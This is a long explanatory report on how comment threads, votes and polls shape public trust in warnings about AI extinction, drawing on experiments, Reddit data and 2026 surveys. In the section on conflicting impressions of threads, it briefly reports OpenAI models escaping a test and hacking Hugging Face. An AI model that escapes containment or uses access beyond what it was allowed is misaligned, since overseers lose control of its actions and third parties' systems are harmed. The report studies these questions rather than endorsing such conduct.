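*Contested science communication*, a 2025 study of newspaper comment sections, describes commenters who accept parts of the science but portray the scientist negatively and give that as their reason for rejecting it. People who only read the comments may reason differently.

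### Damage to articles and news outlets

Most people would hear about Hubinger's estimate from a news story, so a hostile thread could also make them doubt the story or the outlet that published it. In the first of two experiments by Naab and colleagues, 226 German students read an article that called superfoods a sales pitch. Some saw two polite comments that praised the article, and others saw two that called it one-sided and inaccurate. Readers of the critical comments rated the article's credibility at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.64 among readers of the praise.

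That gap is almost 0.9 standard deviations, far larger than the drop that abuse caused for the German scientists. The critical comments gave reasons and addressed the article itself, and superfoods were a fairly new topic in Germany at the time. A group that saw no comments also gave an average of 3.64, so praise seems to have had no effect, as in Donati and Song's experiment. This comparison is slightly imperfect because that group's article also lacked a newspaper's name.

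Uncivil comments can make a news outlet seem less credible even when they don't attack it. Masullo, Tenenboim and Lu (2021), in *Toxic atmosphere effect*, found this in two American experiments with 520 and 1,056 people, and it held when the first several comments were civil. Nieman Lab describes research by the same three people in which mostly civil threads put readers off less than wholly uncivil ones. Moving a few polite comments to the top of a thread may therefore achieve little if the rest are uncivil.

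Some readers react more strongly to uncivil comments than others. *Toxic Talk* (Anderson, Yeo and colleagues, 2018) tested comments below a news blog post on nuclear energy or nanotechnology. Politically conservative readers who had seen uncivil comments thought the post was more biased than any other group did. As with religion in the nanosilver experiment, some other difference between conservatives and other readers might explain this.

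#### Hate aimed at climate activists

Like people who warn about AI, climate activists sound an alarm and irritate many people. In *Credibility at stake*, Schulz-Tomančok and Woschnagg (2024) showed news about climate protection and activism to 486 Austrians, split into seven groups to compare different types of hateful comments. They report that participants found the articles less credible as the hate became more intense, and that explicit hate reduced credibility more than implicit hate.

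The evidence for this is weak. The overall test found no significant difference between the groups, and the conclusion relies on comparing individual groups with the control group. Each group had only about 70 people. Across six independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The gradual decline with intensity makes pure chance less likely, but a larger study could easily fail to find it.

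In *Media Under Siege*, the same two researchers report that the strongest predictor of how credible people found the news was political efficacy, a person's confidence that they can understand and influence politics. People with more of it found the news more credible. As in Gierth and Bromme's studies, readers' existing attitudes mattered more than the comments.

### Can a reply repair the damage?

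Naab and colleagues' second experiment is the best evidence on counter-speech, and the accusation in it was close to the one against Anthropic. An invented news magazine posted an article on Facebook about the importance of vaccination. A commenter called the reporting inaccurate and claimed that the pharmaceutical industry, which profits from vaccines, influences the studies that support them. The researchers varied whether the comment had 33 Likes or none, and whether anyone replied. In total, 464 people rated the article's credibility from 1 to 7. The average was 4.69 in the group that saw no accusation, and the other groups' averages were:

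| Reply to the accusation | Accusation had no Likes | Accusation had 33 Likes |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4.62 | 4.06 |
| A user disagreed with it | 4.66 | 4.67 |
| The magazine's moderator disagreed with it | 4.38 | 4.46 |
| A user agreed with it | 4.35 | 4.32 |

The accusation alone had almost no effect, but with 33 Likes it lowered credibility by about 0.7 standard deviations. Perhaps readers dismissed a lone complaint but took the Likes as a sign that many others shared it. A single reply from another user saying that the article was well written and used reliable sources restored credibility to what it would have been without the accusation.

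The moderator's reply seems to have helped less than the user's. Naab and colleagues averaged the two columns and found that credibility was higher with a user's reply than with no reply (4.67 against 4.34), while credibility with a moderator's reply (4.42) was not significantly different from no reply. But the difference between the user's and the moderator's replies was not quite significant either (p = .062), so the experiment does not establish that moderators are less effective.

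Averaging the columns also hides a difference between accusations with Likes and those without. When the accusation had Likes, it damaged credibility, and the moderator's reply raised credibility from 4.06 to 4.46, about two-thirds of the improvement from the user's reply. When the accusation had no Likes, it did little damage, and credibility was 0.24 points lower with the moderator's reply than without it. Perhaps a publisher makes a complaint look more serious by answering it when nobody has endorsed it. With roughly 50 people in each group, these differences have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so this is only a guess, though one worth testing.

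Naab and colleagues suggest that readers trust an ordinary user more than a moderator because the moderator works for the outlet under attack. The moderator in their study also replied under the magazine's name, and they think an individual reporter might do better.

#### When there is nothing to repair

Another experiment found no benefit from replies. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (Till, 2025) randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to five groups. Four groups watched a four-minute video in which a YouTuber claims that science consists mostly of lies, and the fifth watched unrelated footage. Of the four groups, one saw critical comments below the video that gave facts, one saw comments that attacked the YouTuber personally, one saw a mixture of both, and one saw no comments.

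Participants tended to find the factual comments the most informative and trustworthy. But no type of comment changed the video's effect on trust in scientists, belief in conspiracies or any other attitude that Till measured.

The video had done little harm. When Till combined the four groups that had watched it, they trusted scientists slightly more than the control group did, although they were less interested in research. Most participants already thought highly of science, and the replies had no lost trust to restore. With about 94 people per group, the experiment could also have missed differences smaller than roughly 0.4 standard deviations. It therefore doesn't contradict Naab and colleagues, who found that replies made a difference only where an accusation had lowered credibility.

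Till cites a meta-analysis in which detailed corrections worked better than just labeling a claim as false. Till also describes work by Schmid and Betsch on answering people who reject science. They compared giving the scientific facts with exposing the misleading technique behind the argument. Both helped, neither worked better overall, and combining them had no general advantage. A person replying to an attack on Hubinger could therefore explain either what the estimate refers to or why the attack is unfair, and there is no strong reason to do both.

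### Moderating threads and closing them

In Naab and colleagues' vaccination experiment, deleting the accusation would have protected the article's credibility barely more than a good reply did. Credibility was 4.69 among people who never saw the accusation and 4.67 among people who saw it with 33 Likes and a user's rebuttal. Deleting an attack is still more certain than hoping that someone will answer it.

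A reply also leaves the criticism visible, which is valuable when the criticism is right. Naab and colleagues point out that critical comments can correct poor journalism. A moderator who removed every comment that lowered an article's credibility would protect bad articles along with good ones, and readers couldn't tell which were which.

But replies depend on volunteers, who may not turn up. SciComm Bites' *User Comments* notes that supportive comments on science stories are much rarer than critical ones. It adds that comments can make a story seem controversial even when scientists agree about it, and that comments citing contrary scientific evidence are particularly likely to reduce credibility.

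Besides defending the article, moderators can improve the quality of discussion by asking questions and adding information, according to research by Stroud and others that Naab and colleagues describe. In other studies, people were more willing to join a discussion when a moderator responded to uncivil comments. But readers tend to dislike moderators who try to steer the conversation. These results concern how people discuss a topic, and a better discussion may not change what they believe about it.

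Moderation protects the people under attack, a benefit that experiments on readers don't measure. Some of the journalists interviewed for Engaging News Project's *Journalists and Online Comments* could hide or delete comments themselves, but others had to report an abusive comment to an editor or an outside company and wait. One journalist, whom commenters viciously accused of bias, found the thread so painful that she stopped reading and shut her computer. Egelhofer and colleagues cite evidence that some scientists censor themselves after online attacks. If people who study AI risk do the same, abuse could reduce the number of warnings the public hears even if it doesn't lower trust in the remaining ones.

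Closing comments, as *Popular Science* did in 2013, removes both the attacks and the rebuttals. It may also reduce attention, since opposing comments brought Donati and Song's Facebook ads more clicks. An organization that wants donations might accept fewer clicks, because such comments also reduced pledges, but one that mainly wants people to read a report on AI risk might not.

People can also take the argument elsewhere. SciComm Bites notes that news sites have fewer comment sections than they used to, but comments are still everywhere on social media. Experiments with comment-free groups only test readers of one page, so they don't show what happens if those readers then find the same story on X with 500 replies that the publisher can't control.

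### The charge that AI warnings are self-interested

People who warn about catastrophic AI risk often build or fund AI, and many of their critics attack their motives. These critics accuse AI companies of hype, or talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful. They also accuse them of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules that govern their industry to their own advantage, for example by making the rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

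Both charges cast doubt on a speaker's honesty but not their knowledge. The hype charge works best against someone who obviously understands AI, because critics could more easily dismiss an ignorant person's warning as ignorance. If readers respond as participants did in Gierth and Bromme's studies, these charges will hurt Hubinger's reputation for integrity more than accusations of incompetence would. They may also seem plausible, as the accusation about drug companies did, because there is obviously a lot of money in AI.

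#### How much a motive should count

A speaker's motives are relevant to how much their warning is worth. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence is

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 5 to 95. An expert with nothing to gain has an 80% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. The warning multiplies the reader's odds by 4, raising the estimate to about 17%. Now suppose the expert's employer benefits from alarming the public, which raises the chance of a warning when there is no danger to 60%. The warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.33, raising the estimate to about 6.6%.

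A commenter who reveals the employer's interest therefore gives the reader a good reason to lower their estimate from 17% to 6.6%. But the motive alone is no reason to go below 5%, because even a worthless warning would leave the reader at the 5% they started with. Someone who drops to 1% after reading "they're just selling their product" has mistaken a reason to ignore the warning for evidence of safety.

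The calculation also assumes that the speaker's interests favor alarm. AI companies have reasons to play down the danger too, since frightening claims could put off customers and invite lawsuits or strict regulation. If these reasons are stronger, a warning from inside a company deserves more weight than one from an outsider. A reader who knows only that Anthropic has money at stake can't tell whether it gains more by raising alarm or by playing down the danger. Financial self-interest also doesn't explain why people without a financial stake would give the same warning.

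#### What the experiments imply for AI threads

A typical accusation against Hubinger is a stranger's opinion, like the comments in Gierth and Bromme's studies, but it starts from the undisputed fact that Anthropic sells AI. That makes it more like the conflict of interest in Barnes and colleagues' experiment, which did change what people believed. Egelhofer and colleagues found that belief survived the abuse, but that is less reassuring here because their commenters insulted scientists without alleging any motive.

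The results for Likes in the vaccination experiment suggest that a popular accusation would matter much more than an obscure one. They also suggest that the best reply would come from an ordinary user who points to similar warnings from people outside the industry, because a reply from Anthropic's own account would come from the party under suspicion. Deleting the accusation could be worse, since some readers would take it as proof that the company had something to hide. These predictions rest on a single experiment about a vaccine article, and people may view AI companies differently from a news magazine they had never heard of.

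Survey questions about trust in AI companies need careful reading for the same reason. One person may distrust Anthropic because they think it exaggerates the danger to attract investors, and another because they think it is recklessly building something dangerous. Both would tell a pollster that they don't trust the company's leaders, but the first would discount Hubinger's 10% and the second might think it too low. It would be more useful to ask whether people think the risk is higher or lower than the company says.

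## Who writes comments and what real threads contain

Researchers wrote or selected the comments in almost all of these experiments, and most of the threads were short and one-sided. The experiments show how readers react to such threads, but not how often readers come across them.

To learn what comment threads contain, researchers collect real comments and sort them into categories, a method called content analysis. In *Understanding news-related user comments and their effects* (2024), Kubin, Merz and colleagues reviewed 248 studies of comments on news, found in an April 2022 search. The studies included 131 content analyses, 109 experiments and only 7 surveys. Incivility was a topic in 72 of them, and they disagree about how common it is.

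### How common rude comments are

Studies disagree partly because they compare different things. One study in the review found more civility than hostility under news videos on YouTube. Another found that incivility was more common than deliberative comments, roughly those that give reasons and engage with other people's. Both could be true of the same thread. If 10 out of 100 comments contain insults, 5 make a careful argument and 85 are harmless remarks, then rude comments are rare but twice as common as careful ones.

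Kubin and colleagues report more incivility under political stories, conservative news and local news, and on platforms that allow anonymous comments. Comments on Chilean news were especially rude. A study in Hungary found no change in incivility between 2017 and 2019.

The answer also depends on what researchers count. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) analyzed 929,000 accounts that had posted 14 million toxic comments, such as threats and bullying. Its results offer at least four answers to the question of how toxic Reddit is:

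| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Comments that are toxic | 0.8% |
| Commenting accounts that posted at least one toxic comment | 3.1% |
| Comments of any kind written by those accounts | 33.3% |
| Accounts that took part in a thread with a toxic comment | 55.2% |

Toxic comments are rare, but the accounts that post them are very active, and a single toxic comment can expose everyone in a thread to toxicity. If every comment had a 0.8% chance of being toxic, about 33% of threads with 50 comments would contain at least one toxic comment (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ .33), as would 55% of threads with 100. The true shares are probably lower, because toxic comments cluster in certain communities.

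Facebook estimates that toxic comments make up 0.14–0.15% of all views on its platform, according to *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023). Because this is a share of views, it could fall if Facebook showed toxic comments to fewer people, even if commenters became no more polite.

Researchers know least about some of the platforms where people now hear about AI risk. About 90% of the studies in Kubin and colleagues' review looked only at comments on written articles. Of the 65 studies that covered news on social media, 52 included Facebook, 10 YouTube, 6 Twitter (now X) and 2 Instagram, and none included TikTok.

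### Most people read without writing

In 2025, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and makes videos about AI risks, released a YouTube video on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. By the end of the year it had 8.9 million views and about 35,000 comments, or one for every 250 views. Some people comment or watch more than once, so the share of viewers who commented is not exactly 1 in 250, but it is clearly tiny.

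*What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes research that found the same pattern in political content. A very small group of highly active users produced most of it, while most users only watched.

People who comment also differ from people who don't. According to the studies in Kubin and colleagues' review, women comment less than men and write more civil comments. People in their thirties and forties comment most, and teenagers rarely do. A common motive is to voice disapproval, which is a reason to expect threads to be more negative than the readership. Several studies also found that minority political movements could supply a large majority of the comments in leading newspapers. So even if eight out of ten replies to a warning about AI are dismissive, few of the people who read the warning may share that view.

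People seem to overestimate how common hostile commenters are. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies. On average, participants guessed that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. The figure from platform data is 3%, according to ScienceBlog's *A Handful of Toxic Accounts Are Warping How Americans See Each Other*. Participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when the real share was closer to 8.5%.

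Accounts with at least one toxic comment write a third of everything on Reddit, which makes the guess about the site easier to understand. Someone who judged by the comments they saw, without noticing how many came from the same people, could put the share of such accounts near 33% instead of 3%. The same mistake would distort perceived reader consensus. Ten dismissive comments from three people are weaker evidence of public opinion than ten from ten people, but a reader who doesn't check the usernames will treat them alike.

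### Comments often match the outlet

In *Echo Chambers of Denial*, Walter, Brüggemann and Engesser (2018) studied comments on climate change at news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, India and Switzerland. Comments tended to follow the outlet's dominant opinion, so climate skeptics were more visible at outlets that shared their doubts. The researchers conclude that comment sections act as echo chambers and do little to correct what the outlet publishes.

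They also found that climate denial was more visible in comments in countries where the public debate reflected the scientific consensus. This seems to contradict the first result, but that result compares outlets, while this one compares countries. Perhaps doubters who rarely see their view in their country's news are keener to write it in the comments.

Walter and colleagues say that users adapt to the outlet's opinion. But doubters may choose outlets that agree with them, which would produce the same pattern without anyone changing what they write. Kubin and colleagues also cite studies in which commenters pushed back against the news coverage, so the pattern isn't universal.

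If comments about AI follow the climate pattern, the Jets joke in the Tom's Hardware subheading would attract more mockery of Hubinger than a solemn article about the same estimate. Comments collected from only one of those sites would reflect that site's audience as much as the public's reaction to the warning.

### Votes influence which comments people see

Nobody reads all 35,000 comments under a video. Many sites let readers sort comments by votes, so people who vote early help choose what later readers see.

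*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues (2013) that tested how early votes on a comment affect later ones. The researchers took more than 100,000 comments on a site similar to Reddit and randomly gave each one a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. Comments with a fake upvote were more likely to receive real upvotes afterwards. Comments with a fake downvote received more real downvotes but also more real upvotes, and the two roughly canceled out.

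For AI threads, the result suggests that one early supporter could help an accusation against Hubinger collect more Likes. In Naab and colleagues' experiment, Likes made the accusation against the vaccine article damaging. A hostile voter would find it harder to bury a good rebuttal, because other users tended to offset downvotes.

#### Well-known commenters get extra votes

Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran an 89-week experiment on a similar site, which randomly showed or hid commenters' usernames. More than 6,400 people saw almost 350,000 comments by 3,725 commenters. The researchers estimated that usernames accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in votes associated with how much a commenter writes, their reputation, and whether they and the viewer tend to vote for each other. *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024) reports a range of 15% to 60%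 after a reanalysis of the original data.

These percentages are easy to misread. Commenters with a good reputation received more upvotes even when viewers could not see their names. The coefficient for that advantage was 0.424, and showing the names added another 0.163. The reported percentage for reputation and upvotes is

0.163 / (0.163 + 0.424) ≈ 28%

On a normal page, 28% of the advantage that well-regarded commenters have comes from people recognizing them. The whole statistical model explains only about 7% of the variation in upvotes and 4% of the variation in downvotes, so Chand and colleagues are wrong to write as if the highest figure, 61%, meant that usernames explain over half of all differences in how people vote.

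The drop from 28% to 15% is also mostly not real, because the 15% is for replies, which the original range left out. For votes alone, the reanalysis gives 26% to 60%, almost the same as the original range.

When the site hid usernames, prolific commenters received fewer upvotes than others. Showing their names closed about 60% of that gap (0.127 out of 0.207), so they seem to get votes that their comments wouldn't earn on their own.

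Both experiments measured votes, so they don't show whether readers changed their minds. But they are a reason not to treat a thread's top comments as representative of the whole thread, let alone of its readers.

### A count of comments on an AI extinction essay

Large-scale research on how people talk about AI "remains relatively small", according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). The most detailed count of comments on a warning about extinction comes from a post by gabrielrecc on the forum LessWrong. gabrielrecc had Anthropic's model Claude Fable sort the comments on a *New York Times* guest essay by Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. The model assigned each of 199 comments to one of 29 categories and added up the upvotes.

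Those categories fall roughly into three groups:

| Position on the warning | Comments | Upvotes | Upvotes per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 40 (20%) | 1,665 (38%) | 42 |
| Doubts or dismisses it | 32 (16%) | 429 (10%) | 13 |
| Something else | 127 (64%) | 2,278 (52%) | 18 |

In the first group, commenters call for a slowdown, fear that loss of control is near, or predict that greed will keep the race going regardless of warnings. In the second, commenters say that AI doesn't want anything, that the alarm is marketing, that the threat is overblown, or that extinction doesn't follow from recent incidents. Other groupings are possible, since many comments in the third group, such as calls to jail chief executives, probably come from people who are worried too.

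This thread is very different from the uniform threads in most experiments. On average, out of every ten comments, two accept the warning, one or two reject it, and six are about something else, such as billionaires, the government or science fiction. Mixed threads seemed to influence beliefs less in Chen and Xia's analysis.

Comments in the thread that accepted the warning got, on average, about three times as many upvotes as comments that rejected it. Readers who sort by votes would see a more worried audience than readers who scroll through everything. The difference in upvotes may partly reflect timing, since earlier comments have longer to collect votes.

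The count covers only comments with at least two upvotes, so it may leave out unpopular dismissive comments. gabrielrecc doesn't mention any check by human coders. *New York Times* readers lean left, as gabrielrecc points out, and may distrust AI companies more than other people do. The count also has no category for mockery, so the share of ridicule is unknown. A comment like "Better unplug your toaster tonight" may have been counted as "off-switch talk".

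#### Impressions of threads disagree

One person who replied to gabrielrecc's post had the sense that two dismissive views, that AI doesn't want anything and that the alarm is hype, were the most common ones on YouTube, Reddit and elsewhere. In the *Times* thread, those views made up 12% of comments and 8% of upvotes.

Accounts of how people reacted also conflicted after a group of OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that "few seem ready to acknowledge the implications". But when gabrielrecc had Claude Fable sort comments on the *Times*' coverage of the incident, the theme with the most upvotes was alarm about human survival. Platformer and gabrielrecc may have looked at different people.

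An older forum post, *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers*, describes comments on an Ezra Klein column about AI risk. The most recommended comment, with 910 votes, came from a parent who had always won at chess until their daughter overtook them, and who feared that humans would soon lose every game to AI. Another, with 790 votes, mocked the idea that AI is humanity's most important project. According to the post, comments on AI risk in the *Times* are usually either dismissive or full of general anxiety about technology.

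Comparing this with the 2026 thread does not show that readers have become more worried, because the older post quotes only a few popular comments, with no count of the rest, and the articles were different.

### YouTube, Reddit and X

Of the people who rated the *AI 2027* video on YouTube, 97.3% liked it, but the 363,000 likes equal only about 4% of views, and people like videos for many reasons. Much of the praise that 80,000 Hours quotes is for the lighting, the production and the presenter. Critics called the video speculative or alarmist, or said that chatbots are mere prediction tools that can't become superintelligent. 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many comments made these criticisms, and it says it lacks good data on whether the video changes what viewers do.

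Larger collections of YouTube material don't fill this gap. *Why do people hate AI*, an anonymous web page, analyzed 19,933 comments under 20 popular videos, but it included only videos that were critical of AI or about its dangers. The comments can therefore show what critics complain about, but not how common those complaints are. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) studied 157 videos about AI to learn about public attitudes, but coded only their titles and descriptions, which show what video makers think will attract viewers.

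The most careful Reddit study is *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which collected posts from 25 communities between November 2022 and June 2026. In the 21 communities that exist to support, oppose or debate AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the four general AI communities. A post counted as toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make people leave the discussion. Strong criticism of AI or AI companies didn't count unless it was insulting.

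The targets of toxic posts also differed by community. In communities that support AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it, and in communities that oppose AI, 46.5% attacked people who support it. In the general communities, 67.5% attacked AI systems and companies. So rudeness about AI may look like a fight between two camps or like anger at an industry, depending on which communities someone reads.

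An AI model did most of the labeling. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 766 posts that three people had also labeled. It flagged 79% of the posts that the people considered toxic, and the people agreed with 73% of its flags. These errors are too small to explain a sixfold difference.

Still, these figures are weak evidence about threads on AI extinction. Many of the communities are about AI-generated art or low-quality AI content, and the one called AIDangers supplied only about 2% of the labeled posts from the 21 communities. The researchers labeled only the posts that start threads, not the comments below them. They also ignored images, so a meme that ridicules "doomers" would count as toxic only if its title or text was toxic. A toxicity rate also doesn't measure what people believe, because someone can insult an AI company with or without thinking that its products will kill everyone.

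When a new image generator caused a controversy in March 2025, the number of posts in the 21 communities rose by 141%, but the share of toxic posts stayed between 28% and 32%. A sudden rise in attention to AI risk could likewise bring many more comments without increasing the share that are toxic.

**X.** Such a wave came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Hubinger's estimate, given on X, was made while backing Coxon's claim. Two other Anthropic researchers also supported Coxon.

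No one seems to have published a count of how many replies to Coxon agreed with the warning, disagreed with it or mocked it. Lichtenberg treats "over 100 million accounts" as a sign that the public has become open to such warnings, but a view count isn't a count of accounts, and it includes people who scrolled past the post or laughed at it. The article also gives a reason for caution, which is that people in a cascade repeat a claim because they keep seeing it. This can make agreement look far more common than it is, whether the claim is true or false.

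### Why sentiment scores can't show an effect on readers

Researchers often measure large threads with software that scores whether the words are positive or negative. These scores don't measure whether a commenter agrees with a warning about AI. "I'm terrified that Hubinger is right" uses negative words but supports the warning, while "Great, I love a good robot apocalypse" uses positive words to mock it. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) reports a related problem with tweets about an open letter on AI training. The sentiment scores did not show a change in the conversation that the researchers could see for themselves, so they added a count of keywords.

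Even if researchers classified every comment correctly, the results would describe only the people who write comments. Suppose dismissive comments became more common after an AI company published a reassuring statement, and worry about extinction then fell in polls. The comments might have reassured the public, but the company's statement could instead have reassured both commenters and the wider public.

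### Automated comments

Comment counts can also include comments that no person wrote. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI system that fact-checked YouTube videos and posted comments below them to start debates, using an account openly identified as an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably as spam, but the researchers found ways to get later ones through. Some received likes and replies agreeing with them, while others got no reaction. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further.

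The videos were about dieting and the "manosphere", a group of online communities focused on masculinity and often hostile to feminism. The test therefore shows that automated comments can draw real people into a discussion, but not how many such comments appear under warnings about AI. A less honest operator would also omit the label that identified this system as automated. Zerback and colleagues found that fake comments can change readers' opinions. Fake votes alone might also influence a thread about AI, since a single fake upvote attracted real ones in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment.

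## What surveys show about belief in AI catastrophe

Very few people who read a warning about AI comment on it, so pollsters have to ask the rest what they believe. Several American pollsters did so in September 2026, soon after Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic spread on X.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), in which 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not.

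The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for *Politico* between September 13 and 15 about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of those polled, 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", a total of 63% (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

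Two other polls from that autumn are weaker evidence about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but such harm could fall far short of extinction. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing too fast, but someone who fears only for their job could say the same.

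### Concern, likelihood and priority

Earlier in 2026, pollsters got much lower figures by asking different questions. YouGov (2026) asked people how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" instead of AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine *The Argument* that asked voters how likely extinction was and, separately, what their top two issues were.

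| Poll | What it asked about | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | US adults, released September 30, 2026 | 73% concerned |
| *Politico* | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 2,064 adults, September 13–15, 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 1,099 adult citizens, March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% concerned |
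| YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 2,177 adults, February–March 2026 | 41% concerned |
| Jain | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 3,008 registered voters, May 29–June 3, 2026 | 27% likely |
| Jain | Top two issues | Same voters | 6% named AI |

Quinnipiac's question is easier to agree with than YouGov's, because a potential threat to human survival may never end the human race. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned, compared with about 74% in Quinnipiac's poll. So the "not sure" option explains less than a third of the gap. The rest could come from the wording or from events in the months between the two polls.

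Concern about "a technology" ending humanity should be at least as common as concern about AI doing so, because technology includes both AI and nuclear weapons. In the two YouGov results, it was four points lower. That difference is within the margin of error, but clearly not many more people said they were worried when asked the broader question. Many respondents may be reporting how they feel about whatever the question names rather than adding up the ways humanity could end.

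Answers to questions about the size of a risk are also hard to turn into probabilities. Anna, the imaginary reader who puts the risk at 5%, could reasonably call that "moderate" because everyone's life is at stake, but she would not call extinction likely. The 17% who chose "almost certain" sound far more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose estimate was more than 10%, though some of them may have been expressing alarm and not a probability. Hubinger's estimate was also for the next decade. A person who expects AI to have outlasted humanity a thousand years from now could call extinction likely and still think Hubinger is wrong.

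The format of the question also affects the results. In an older survey on nine possible causes of extinction, YouGov found that 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44% thought the same of AI. When YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war.

#### Few who expect extinction treat AI as a top issue

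In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% thought so but did not list AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction (2 / 27) named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 / 73). Both figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had little connection with treating AI as a political priority.

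Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is a stronger claim than the poll supports. They may care but think that politicians can't help or that the danger is far off. Limiting them to two issues also leaves little room for anything besides problems they face now.

Support for slowing AI down is also a poor measure of belief in catastrophe. Engagious (2026), in research on political messages about AI, found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Responses also depend on the options a poll offers. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac's poll offered four choices, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% wanted to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety.

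### The trend since 2023

To measure a trend, pollsters have to keep asking the same question, as YouGov has done with its question about the end of the human race. It started with a one-day poll in April 2023 and another that November. YouGov (2025) reports the figures for the following year and a half.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
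| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern in spring 2026 was almost exactly the same as three years earlier. It had risen eight points since March 2025, but most of that rise looks like a recovery from a dip. The dip may be partly due to chance, since each recent poll has a margin of error of about four points.

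Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar plateau with a broader question about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, most recently in June 2026.

The best evidence that worry rose after that comes from YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives. The high figures from Quinnipiac and *Politico* don't show a rise, because there are no earlier results to compare them with.

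### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

The 19-point change among liberals is too large to be noise. If a YouGov sample of 1,100 includes about 300 liberals, the margin of error for them is about seven points in one survey and about ten points for a change between two surveys. If liberals make up a quarter of the public, their change alone would raise the national figure by about five points. The one-point change among conservatives is well within the margin of error.

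The two groups started out almost equally worried, and only one group's level of worry changed. In the nanosilver experiment, by contrast, opinion polarized, with supporters and opponents of a technology moving in opposite directions.

Other polls show a smaller gap. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. In YouGov's survey about "a technology", 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Many Democrats don't call themselves liberal, which may be why the gap between parties is narrower than the gap between ideologies.

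The split may also be recent. A Clearer Thinking study of Americans' worries about AI, using data from October 2025, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. But the overall score combined 16 worries, so there could still have been a political split over extinction.

#### The "hoax" remark

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). This remark probably did not cause the partisan split in YouGov's results. YouGov's article was online by September 15, and its longer surveys take three or four days, so most of the interviews probably took place before Trump spoke. YouGov has also asked this question in one-day polls, so some interviews may have followed the remark. Even then, a day is very little time for one remark to move liberals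 by 19 points, and conservatives were about as worried as in 2023.

The *Politico* interviews took place before, on and after the day of the remark. Two later polls give some idea of how Republicans felt once they had had a chance to hear it:

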